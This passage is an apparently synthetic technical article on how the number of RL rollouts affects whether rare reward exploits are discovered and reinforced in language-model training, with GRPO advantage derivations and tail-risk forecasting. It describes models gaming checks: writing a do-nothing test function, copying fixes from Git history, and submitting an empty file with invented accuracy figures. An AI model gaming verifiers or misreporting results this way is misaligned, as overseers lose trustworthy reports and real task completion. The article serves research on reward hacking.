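# Rollout volume and the discovery of rare reward exploits

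## What rollouts, rewards and exploits are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it for work that a program can check, such as mathematics and software. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so a model may learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

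Because the model trains on its own attempts, it can learn such a trick only after one of them happens to contain it. A trick with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will probably not appear in a run of a hundred thousand attempts, but will almost certainly appear in a run of five million. Even if the trick appears, the model may not learn it.

### Policies and rollouts

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation, from stochastic policies, which choose at random according to a set of probabilities. A language model in training has a stochastic policy. Based on the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. The software then draws one of these tokens, and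 the process repeats with the longer text.

A rollout is one attempt at a task by the model being trained, from the prompt to the last token, including the output of any tools the model ran. Textbooks also call it a trajectory or an episode, and NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, the glossary for its training software, treats "rollout" and "trajectory" as synonyms.

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The same prompt can yield a different rollout on each draw, and an unusual course of action is usually rare rather than impossible. How rare it is depends on how many unusual choices it needs. If a trick takes one odd decision that the model makes once in a thousand tries, a few thousand rollouts will probably include it. If it takes four decisions in a row, each that unlikely, the chance per rollout falls to one in a trillion. A trick's starting probability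 is the chance that a single rollout contains it before training begins.

### Rewards and exploits

The reward is a number that the training software uses to measure how well a rollout did. In games and simulated control, rewards can arrive throughout the rollout. For language models, a single reward usually arrives at the end, from a component that NVIDIA's glossary calls the verifier. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a verifier that checked mathematical answers against known results and ran code against predefined test cases. The company added a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the required tags, but deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning itself.

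A developer wants a coding model to write programs that work, but the verifier measures whether they pass certain tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that, because the reward only partly specifies the objective, training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent just as it would reinforce a real solution. An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is the use of exploits by a trained model.

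*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) builds a clean example from 992 medium and hard problems on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. One problem asks for the largest number that can be made by joining the binary forms of three given integers in some order (for 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 30). The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function. A model can therefore write its own `run_tests()`, and the verifier will run that version. A rollout earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real test suite, typically dozens of checks, or the model's own check.

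One possible rollout on that problem solves it and earns 3.5. Another is an honest attempt with a bug and earns 0.5. A third writes code that returns 0 for every input, adds a `run_tests()` that checks nothing, and also earns 3.5. When the model can rarely solve a problem, the exploit is by far the easiest way to get full reward.

Deng and colleagues' detector covers slightly more than the definition of an exploit above. It also flags rollouts that solve the problem and add an overly lenient test function, as well as failed attempts to cheat. Their hacking rates can therefore exceed the share of rollouts rewarded because of the loophole.

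They planted this loophole on purpose, but similar ones occur by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training models to work on software projects. In some rollouts, the model pulled the finished fix out of Git history, the project's record of its past versions. In others, it copied a working implementation from a leftover build folder. The developers removed the leaked material and protected the test files.

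Exploits also persist in finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks and logged every command. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check the submission, inferred that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Its exploit rate across the benchmark was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining but went through far less reinforcement learning. The comparison links reward hacking to the later stages of training but doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the two models differ in everything that came after pretraining. It also doesn't show when the exploits emerged, because Thaman tested the models after training had ended.

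### How training uses rollouts

Most reinforcement learning of language models is on-policy. OpenAI's *Part 2* defines this to mean that each update uses only data produced by the most recent version of the policy. One training step goes as follows.

1. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the current model answers each of them several times.
2. The verifier scores every rollout.
3. The software compares each score with a baseline. The difference is the rollout's advantage: how much better it did than one would expect.
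4. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

The changed model then answers the next batch, and the old rollouts have no further use.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network and has since become a common choice. GRPO groups all the rollouts for one prompt in one step and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides each reward's difference from the baseline by the spread of rewards within the group, so a rollout's advantage reflects how far its reward is from those of the others. The group size,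 or number of rollouts per group, was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model's answers become more like those marked correct and less like the others.

Advantage is relative to the other rollouts in the group, so an exploit that scores full marks is strongly reinforced if the other fifteen rollouts fail, and not at all if they are all correct. GRPO, in its usual form, also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update therefore makes the three lines of `run_tests()` that earned the points more likely, along with the useless method above them and the comments around them.

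On-policy training is also a nearly closed loop. If no rollout contains a behaviour, there is no advantage to compute for it, and no update can reinforce it directly. Updates can still make it more likely indirectly, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. Deng and colleagues model how a hack on one problem raises the chance of hacking on others, and reinforcing a related behaviour could similarly make an exploit more likely before it has appeared in any rollout. Training on demonstrations or on rollouts collected earlier opens the loop, since that data can contain exploits absent from the current policy's rollouts.

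In practice, rollouts do not always come from the most recent version of the model. The software that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the last update in each round used outputs from a model that was fifteen updates out of date.

### Rollout volume

The total number of rollouts in a run, its rollout volume, is the product of three settings: prompts per step, rollouts per prompt (the group size) and training steps. Consider an invented run with 16 prompts per step, 16 rollouts for each prompt and 400 steps. Each step produces 256 rollouts, and the whole run produces

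$$16 \times 16 \times 400 = 102{,}400.$$

This invented run will serve as the worked example from here on. It is about the size of a modest academic experiment. Deng and colleagues' runs use 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each by default, and some go to 400 steps. Training at a large laboratory can involve far more rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step with 16 outputs each for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, 52 times as many as the invented run.

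Steps, prompts per step and rollouts per prompt have different effects, even when their product is the same. More steps mean more rollouts from a model that training has already changed. More rollouts per prompt enlarge the group against which each rollout is compared. More prompts per step spread the attempts over more tasks, which matters when only some tasks contain the flaw. If the hypothetical run works through Deng and colleagues' 992 problems in turn, one pass takes 62 steps, so 400 steps make about six and a half passes and give each problem roughly 103 rollouts. An exploit that works on every problem has 102,400 chances to appear, while one that works on a single problem, perhaps because only that project left its Git history accessible, has about a hundred.

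Rollout volume also doesn't measure compute, because rollouts can differ in length. Deng and colleagues capped theirs at 1,536 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-AI allowed up to 65,536 in the last part of R1-Zero's training.

### Discovery and reinforcement

For an exploit to become a habit, some rollout must first contain it and earn reward for it, which is discovery. Training must then make it more common, which is reinforcement. Deng and colleagues use both to explain why runs with more rollouts per prompt can turn to hacking earlier. They offer as a natural intuition that more rollouts raise the probability that a rare hack is "discovered and subsequently reinforced". Their result is the step at which half of all rollouts hack, which does not show how much of the acceleration comes from discovery and how much from reinforcement.

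A high learning rate and full marks for an exploit have no effect if its starting probability is too low for it to appear in the rollouts sampled. Sampling settings can also rule an exploit out. Deng and colleagues, like many others, used a filter that samples only from the most likely tokens, which together hold 95% of the probability. If the exploit needs a token that always falls outside that set, its chance is zero however many rollouts are sampled, until training changes the probabilities.

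A failed attempt at an exploit does not count as discovery, and it can make later attempts less likely. Under the reward described above, if a rollout writes its own test function with a syntax error, the code fails to compile and the rollout earns nothing, which is less than an honest failure earns. Training then makes everything in that rollout less likely, including the attempt to cheat.

A model can find an exploit and still not be reinforced for it. In the simplest case, every rollout in a group scores the same, so the advantage is zero for all of them. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are too easy or too hard, or when the model's answers have grown alike. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem as vanishing advantage signals that cause learning to stagnate. Both papers treat the missing signal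 as a defect in ordinary learning, but it can also accidentally prevent an exploit from being reinforced. For example, if the model writes its own test function in one rollout and solves the problem correctly in the other fifteen, all sixteen earn 3.5 points and the exploit gets no advantage.

An update that reinforces an exploit can have too small an effect to last. If one rewarded rollout doubles the exploit's probability, from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, the next instance is still about 200 steps away on average at 256 rollouts per step. The updates in between change the same parameters and may undo the increase. The exploit becomes common only if it appears often enough for reinforcement to outpace this loss.

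Distinguishing discovery from reinforcement helps in reading experiments, because the settings affect them differently. The number of steps mostly affects discovery, and the learning rate mostly affects reinforcement. Group size affects both, since a larger group has more chances to hit the exploit and also changes the other rollouts it appears with. An experiment that varies only group size and reports only the end result does not show how much of the effect came from discovery and how much from reinforcement.

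### Exploits that appear and biases that build up

The exploits described so far are discrete, meaning that a rollout either contains one or does not. A flawed reward can also do damage without the model discovering such an exploit. Suppose the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer, and its training data happened to favour long answers. Answers in any group vary in length, so the longer ones have a slight advantage from the first step, and each update moves the model being trained a little further towards long answers.

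When DeepSeek-AI built a helpfulness reward model for the later DeepSeek-R1 from 66,000 pairs of answers, it matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to limit length bias. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. Limiting the steps is a sensible remedy for drift, where harm grows with the number of steps. It also makes a discrete exploit less likely to turn up, but does little about one that has already taken over.

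Some cases fall in between. Deng and colleagues built a second loophole in which the prompt shows a few example tests and the verifier accepts code that passes only those. Many rollouts earned full reward this way from the start, because a partly correct program often passes the examples. Rollouts that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer at first, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

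## The chance that a rare exploit is sampled at all

If the model stayed the same throughout the run, the chance that at least one rollout contains a given exploit would depend only on the exploit's starting probability $p$ and the number of rollouts $N$. Training changes the model at every step, but most of the arithmetic still holds after correcting for this.

### The sampling formula

One rollout misses the exploit with probability $1-p$. If the rollouts are independent, all $N$ of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one contains it is

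$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. That makes $(1-p)^N$ very close to $e^{-Np}$, and

$$P(\text{found}) \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

The product $Np$ is the expected number of rollouts that contain the exploit. For a rare exploit, the chance of sampling it at least once depends almost entirely on this product, so an exploit ten times rarer needs about ten times as many rollouts for the same chance.

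An exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in the invented run of 102,400 rollouts, where $Np$ is 1.024. Doubling the number of rollouts raises that chance to 87%. In the original run, the expected number of occurrences is about one, but the exploit never appears in 36% of such runs, appears exactly once in 37%, and appears more than once in 27%. Two researchers who run the same code with different random seeds would disagree 46% of the time about whether the exploit ever appeared.

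The number of rollouts needed to find the exploit follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/p$. For this exploit, the mean is 100,000 rollouts, or about 391 steps of 256. The distribution has a long tail, so a run must be much longer than the mean to find the exploit reliably. Setting $e^{-Np}$ to 0.05 gives $N = \ln(20)/p$, or about $3/p$, for a 95% chance of finding it. That is about 300,000 rollouts, nearly three times the length of the invented run.

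By the same calculation, if 102,400 rollouts from a fixed model contain no exploit, we can rule out with 95% confidence only exploits that occur in more than about 1 in 34,000 rollouts.

The table gives the chance of at least one find for four run lengths. The last column is the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

| Starting probability | 10,240 rollouts | 102,400 (invented run) | 1,024,000 | 5.3 million |
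|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 64% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.7% | 64% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 9.7% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 5.2% |

In a run of $N$ rollouts, whether the model samples an exploit is uncertain mainly when the exploit's starting probability is within about a factor of ten of $1/N$. The model almost certainly samples exploits that are much more common than this and misses those that are much rarer.

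### When the probability differs between prompts

A behaviour can be common on one prompt and almost absent on another. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in grade-school maths questions. For one configuration of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about 82% of failures co-occurred with a specific value in the question, such as a fraction of 2/7 in a problem about blue balls.

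The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model samples a rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model paraphrase harmful questions 25 times each and estimated how often several safety-trained models would answer them. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst paraphrase. Harmful answers are not reward exploits, but both are behaviours that a model samples rarely, and nothing suggests that exploits are less sensitive to wording.

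For a fixed list of prompts, differences in how often each prompt elicits the exploit hardly affect the chance of finding it somewhere. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ and every prompt gets $k$ rollouts, the chance of never finding the exploit is the product of the $(1-p_i)^k$, which is close to $e^{-N\bar p}$, where $\bar p$ is the average over prompts. Suppose an exploit works on only one of the 992 coding problems in the invented run and appears there once in 100 rollouts. The average is about 1 in 100,000, the problem gets roughly 103 rollouts, and the chance of finding the exploit is again about 64%.

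The share of prompts on which the exploit has appeared can grow far more slowly. Researchers have studied this quantity mainly for correct answers and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Earlier work had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts $k$, roughly as $ak^{-b}$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because the chance that all $k$ attempts fail on any one prompt is $(1-p_i)^k$, where $p_i$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially. They checked 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts and found the exponential fall on each, including for models whose average followed a power law.

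The explanation is that the average mixes prompts with very different probabilities. After $k$ attempts, nearly every prompt with a probability well above $1/k$ has succeeded, and the remaining failures come from prompts below that level. The average therefore falls only as fast as the supply of very hard prompts thins out near zero. Let $f(p)$ be the density of the single-attempt probability across prompts. The average success rate after $k$ attempts is

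$$\text{pass}(k) = 1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law if and only if the density does near zero.

*Sufficiency.* If, for all small $p$, $f(p) = C\,p^{\,b-1} + O(p^{\,b-1+\theta})$ with $b$, $C$ and $\theta$ positive, then for large $k$

$$-\log \text{pass}(k) \sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

*Necessity.* If $-\log \text{pass}(k) \sim A\,k^{-b}$ for large $k$, with $A$ and $b$ positive, then under mild regularity conditions, as $p$ approaches zero,

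$$f(p) \sim \frac{A}{\Gamma(b)}\,p^{\,b-1}.$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of the first result. For large $k$, only small $p$ contributes to the integral, so one can replace $f(p)$ by $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ and $(1-p)^k$ by $e^{-pk}$. Substituting $z = pk$ then pulls out a factor of $k^{-b}$ and leaves the integral that defines $\Gamma(b)$.

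Suppose $p$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The density is 10, so $C$ is 10, $b$ is 1 and the share of prompts where the exploit hasn't been found is about $10/k$. That share is 9.6% after 103 attempts per prompt and about 1% after 1,030. If every prompt instead had the average probability of 0.05, the share would be only 0.5% after 103 attempts and effectively zero after 1,030. The share falls more slowly when $b$ is smaller. With $b = 1/2$, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues treat exponents below 1 as the common case for language models.

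The power law does not always hold. Jailbreaks of Meta's Llama 3 8B succeeded on every harmful prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts, and the attacks' average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Exploits can depart from the power law in the other direction. If the loophole is absent from 30% of prompts, the exploit has zero probability on those prompts, and the share of prompts where it is found levels off at 70%. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the per-prompt probabilities have a density, which rules out a group of prompts at exactly zero.

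Telling these cases apart is hard because a prompt with zero finds in 100 attempts could have a success probability of 1 in 1,000 or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues assume a family of distributions and choose the member that matches the observed share of prompts with zero finds. On synthetic data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this by averaging $1-(1-p)^k$ over such a fitted distribution to forecast success at much larger $k$. These forecasts depend on the distribution's assumed shape in the range where there is no data.

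### How many different exploits a run finds

An environment can have many flaws. Suppose it has $M$ exploits with starting probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$. The chance of finding exploit $j$ is $1-(1-p_j)^N$, and expected values add even if the exploits are related, so the expected number found is

$$E(N) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_j)^N\right].$$

How fast this sum grows depends on how many exploits there are at each level of rarity. Suppose there are ten with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, ten with 1 in 10,000, and so on down to ten with 1 in 100 million, making sixty in all. A run of 10,240 rollouts finds 17.5 of them on average, and each tenfold increase in rollouts adds ten, giving 27.5 at 102,400 rollouts and 37.5 at 1,024,000.

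The chance of finding an exploit depends only on $Np$, the number of rollouts times the exploit's probability per rollout. Multiplying $N$ by ten gives each exploit the chance that one ten times more common had before, so it extends discovery to exploits about ten times rarer. If exploits are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of $p$, each tenfold increase in $N$ finds about the same number of new ones, and the total grows with the logarithm of $N$. This continues until no rarer exploits remain, which in the example happens at sixty exploits.

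The even spread is an assumption, and other spreads give other growth rates. If each tenfold drop in probability brought twice as many exploits, each tenfold increase in rollouts would uncover about twice as many new exploits as the last. This is plausible where exploits combine several unusual decisions, since longer combinations are both rarer and more numerous. If an environment has only a few obvious flaws, the number of exploits found flattens early. Schaeffer and colleagues' distributions describe one behaviour across many prompts, so they don't show how probability varies across different exploits. Only counts from runs of very different sizes, including production runs, could show that.

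### Forecasting the most exploitable prompt

A single very exploitable prompt can be enough for discovery. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that uses a small sample of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among a much larger number $n$. The method was developed for a finished model that answers billions of queries, so the model is fixed, as in the formula above.

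For each prompt in the sample, they estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line in the upper tail of many distributions. Extending the line to the point where $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and inverting the formula for $\psi$ turns it back into a probability.

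On this model, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor below 1. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour once in a million samples and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The exponent, in powers of ten, falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast rate is then about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (an exponent of 2.67) and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. With around a hundred rollouts per prompt, the behaviour is likely to appear on a prompt with a rate of 1 in 60.

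Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, with four Anthropic models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores. Of the method's forecasts, 72% were within one order of magnitude. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time.

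They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ answers shows the behaviour when each prompt gets one answer. This is the sampling formula with a different $p$ for each prompt. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to elicit the behaviour.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trace forecast errors to random noise from the small sample, a tail that curves away from a straight line, and rare kinds of prompt missing from the sample. Noise raises forecasts on average when ten points are fitted with the usual procedure, while missing kinds of prompt lower them. On real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and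 colleagues had generated their prompts for each substance by giving another model a single instruction, which probably made them more uniform than real prompts.

For reward exploits, the serious problem is that a sample may contain no prompts of the kind that makes the exploit possible. If one software project in a thousand still has the finished fix in its Git history, a sample of 100 projects will usually contain none, and its highest scores won't show what the model would do with the leak. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail becomes easier to forecast, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to know about the current model.

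Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used these estimates to predict the worst case on unseen prompts, with good results, but the test was easy because it split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions at random, so almost every question had versions on both sides of the split.

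*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates small probabilities with subset simulation, which needs only the model's answers. The method samples prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe answers, generates more prompts near those, and repeats. This breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones that are easy to estimate, and as few as 200 evaluations can suffice. The estimate depends on the distribution of prompts, and the paper warns against reading it as a rate in deployment. The method also needs a severity measure that rises gradually, such as answer length. A rollout either overwrites the test function or doesn't, so an exploit like this has no intermediate steps unless someone invents a score for near misses.

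### Where the formula breaks

The policy changes during training, so $p$ changes too. If step $t$ has $n_t$ rollouts and the exploit's probability is then $p_t$, the chance of a find by the end is

$$P(\text{found}) \approx 1-\exp\Big(-\sum_t n_t\,p_t\Big).$$

In the hypothetical run, an exploit that starts with a probability of 1 in a million has a 10% chance of appearing if that probability stays constant. If other updates make it ten times more likely halfway through, the chance rises to 43%. An exploit that starts at 1 in 100,000 has a 64% chance of appearing if its probability stays constant, and a 43% chance if it becomes ten times rarer halfway through.

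Longer runs may not make discovery more likely. If honest training halves that second exploit's probability every 50 steps, the sum converges, and the chance of ever finding the exploit is 17% however long the run continues. A measurement of $p$ before training therefore predicts discovery only to the extent that $p$ stays constant, though developers can repeat importance sampling on later versions of the model.

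A fixed model samples rollouts of one prompt independently, but they also share any loophole in that prompt, so either all of them have access to it or none does. Suppose that one coding problem in 50,000 has a flaw that the model exploits in half its attempts. The average probability across all problems is 1 in 100,000, and the formula gives the invented run a 64% chance of sampling the exploit at least once. But a run with 992 problems has only a 2% chance of including a flawed one. If it does, the first sixteen rollouts of that problem will almost certainly contain the exploit several times.

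Meir and colleagues prove more generally that, for any spread of difficulties, trying each problem once before retrying any failures reaches successes in the fewest attempts, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Sixteen rollouts on sixteen new prompts are therefore at least as good for discovery as sixteen on one prompt. GRPO can't go as far as one rollout per prompt, since a lone rollout is its own baseline and has no advantage.

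Finally, top-p sampling, the filter used in Deng and colleagues' runs, can set $p$ to exactly zero, and then $1-(1-p)^N$ is zero for every $N$. Whether the filter removes a token depends on the probabilities of the alternatives as well as the token's own. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is removed if another token has nearly all the rest, but might be kept if the model spreads probability over hundreds of continuations. An exploit has a starting probability of zero only if the filter blocks every way of writing it. The rollouts that remain possible become slightly more likely, because the filter rescales the remaining probabilities.

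Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the most extreme filter. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 questions with greedy decoding, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question from the unfiltered distribution, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. An estimate of $p$ is therefore valid only for the sampling settings used to measure it. A developer who measures an exploit at 1 in 10,000 without a filter may then train with a filter that prevents it from ever appearing.

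## What one rewarded exploit does to the model

When a rollout contains the exploit and earns the reward, the size of the resulting update depends on the other rollouts in its group. A success gets its largest advantage when every other rollout fails.

### One find in a group

Take a prompt that the model cannot solve honestly. The verifier gives 1 to a rollout that passes and 0 to one that fails, and exactly one of the $G$ rollouts passes, by using the exploit. The average reward is $1/G$, so this rollout (the finder) is $(G-1)/G$ above the average and each of the others is $1/G$ below it. The standard deviation, GRPO's measure of spread, is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing by it gives

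$$A_{\text{finder}} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

At the invented run's group size of 16, the rollout that finds the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. At a group size of 64, they get 7.94 and −0.13. In general, if $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Each success in an evenly split group gets 1, so a lone success among 16 gets almost four times the advantage for the same reward.

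The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages when every failure earns the same amount, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation remove any shift or scale. Under Deng and colleagues' reward, an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5 and an exploit earns 3.5, but the advantages are still 3.87 for the exploit and −0.26 for each failure. Partial credit changes them slightly: if three of the fifteen failures don't compile and earn 0, the exploit's advantage is 3.75, the failures that compile get −0.12, and those that don't get −0.77.

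Software also differs in how it computes the spread. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ and lowers the finder's advantage at $G=16$ from 3.87 to 3.75. The paper shows that the squared advantages then add up to $G-1$ in every group with mixed rewards. With one find among 16, the finder accounts for 15/16 of that total.

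Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the resulting update exactly, for rewards of 0 or 1 and a model of any size. Let $s_i$ be the change in parameters that would most increase the probability of rollout $i$. If $k$ rollouts succeed, one GRPO step on the prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the average of $s_i$ over the successes and $\bar s_{-}$ the average over the failures. With one find, $\bar s_{+}$ comes from a single rollout, and only further finds can average out its accidental features, such as its variable names.

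### The expected push on a rare exploit

The effect of group size on an exploit's growth is easiest to see in a model far simpler than a real network. Each rollout either uses the exploit, with probability $p$, or fails. The policy's only parameter is the exploit's log-odds, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. While $p$ is small, adding 0.1 to $\theta$ makes the exploit about 10% more likely.

The derivative of a rollout's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for an exploit and $-p$ for a failure. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the terms in $p$ cancel, and the push on $\theta$ is the sum of the exploit rollouts' advantages divided by $G$. With $k$ exploits in the group,

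$$g = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2} \;\text{ without the division}, \qquad g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \;\text{ with it.}$$

The number of exploits $k$ follows a binomial distribution, and the average of $k(G-k)$ is $G(G-1)p(1-p)$. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected push is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}.$$

This barely depends on $G$, because raising the group size from 16 to 64 only raises the factor $(G-1)/G$ from 0.94 to 0.98. The formula agrees with a lemma in *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) that the expected sum of squared distances from the group's average is $(G-1)p(1-p)$.

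With the division, the expected push is a sum that Bay and Yearick write out in full:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}.$$

While $Gp$ is small, almost every group that contains the exploit contains it once. This happens with probability about $Gp$, and the push is then $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g] \approx p\sqrt{G-1}.$$

Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt makes each group four times as likely to contain the exploit, but roughly halves how strongly each instance pushes the model toward it, from 0.24 to 0.12. The expected push therefore about doubles, from $3.87p$ to $7.94p$, where $p$ is the chance that a single rollout uses the exploit.

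The gain shrinks as the exploit becomes more likely. When the exploit's probability $p$ is 1 in 100, the same change in group size multiplies the expected push by 1.8, but when $p$ is 1 in 10, it does so by only 1.14. For very large groups, the push levels off at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Bay and Yearick calculate that an outcome with a 5% chance needs 69 rollouts to reach 95% of that limit, while one with a 50% chance needs 11.

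Group size therefore matters even when the number of rollouts per step is fixed. Suppose a developer runs 1,024 rollouts per step and the exploit works equally well on every prompt. With a fixed model, 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each and 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each give the same chance of finding the exploit. But the expected push, averaged over the prompts, is $3.87p$ with groups of 16 and $7.94p$ with groups of 64. Adding prompts at a fixed group size leaves the expected push per step unchanged, but the actual push varies less from step to step.

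*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) supports these formulas without relying on the one-parameter policy. It proves that, for any model, the reward part of a GRPO update is, on average, the gradient of the success probability times a weight that depends only on $G$ and $p$. The weight lies between $2(G-1)/G$ and $\sqrt{G-1}$, and it approaches the upper bound as $p$ goes to zero. The range is 1.9 to 3.9 for groups of 16 and 2.0 to 7.9 for groups of 64.

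*Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats the update as continuous in time and sorts answers into good and bad. The share of bad answers $p$ then changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\big(f(\text{good}) - f(\text{bad})\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $f$ is the average advantage of each class. The paper compares this to natural selection. Nothing in the equation depends on which answers the developers wanted. If a flaw in the verifier gives the bad answers a higher average advantage, their share grows. The squared factor makes the growth very slow while the bad answers are rare, which affects how long an exploit takes to spread.

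An idealised analysis gives rare successes an even larger boost. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) supposes that each iteration solves the training objective exactly, subject to a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model. Its recursion sets the new log-odds of success to the reference model's value plus

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}},$$

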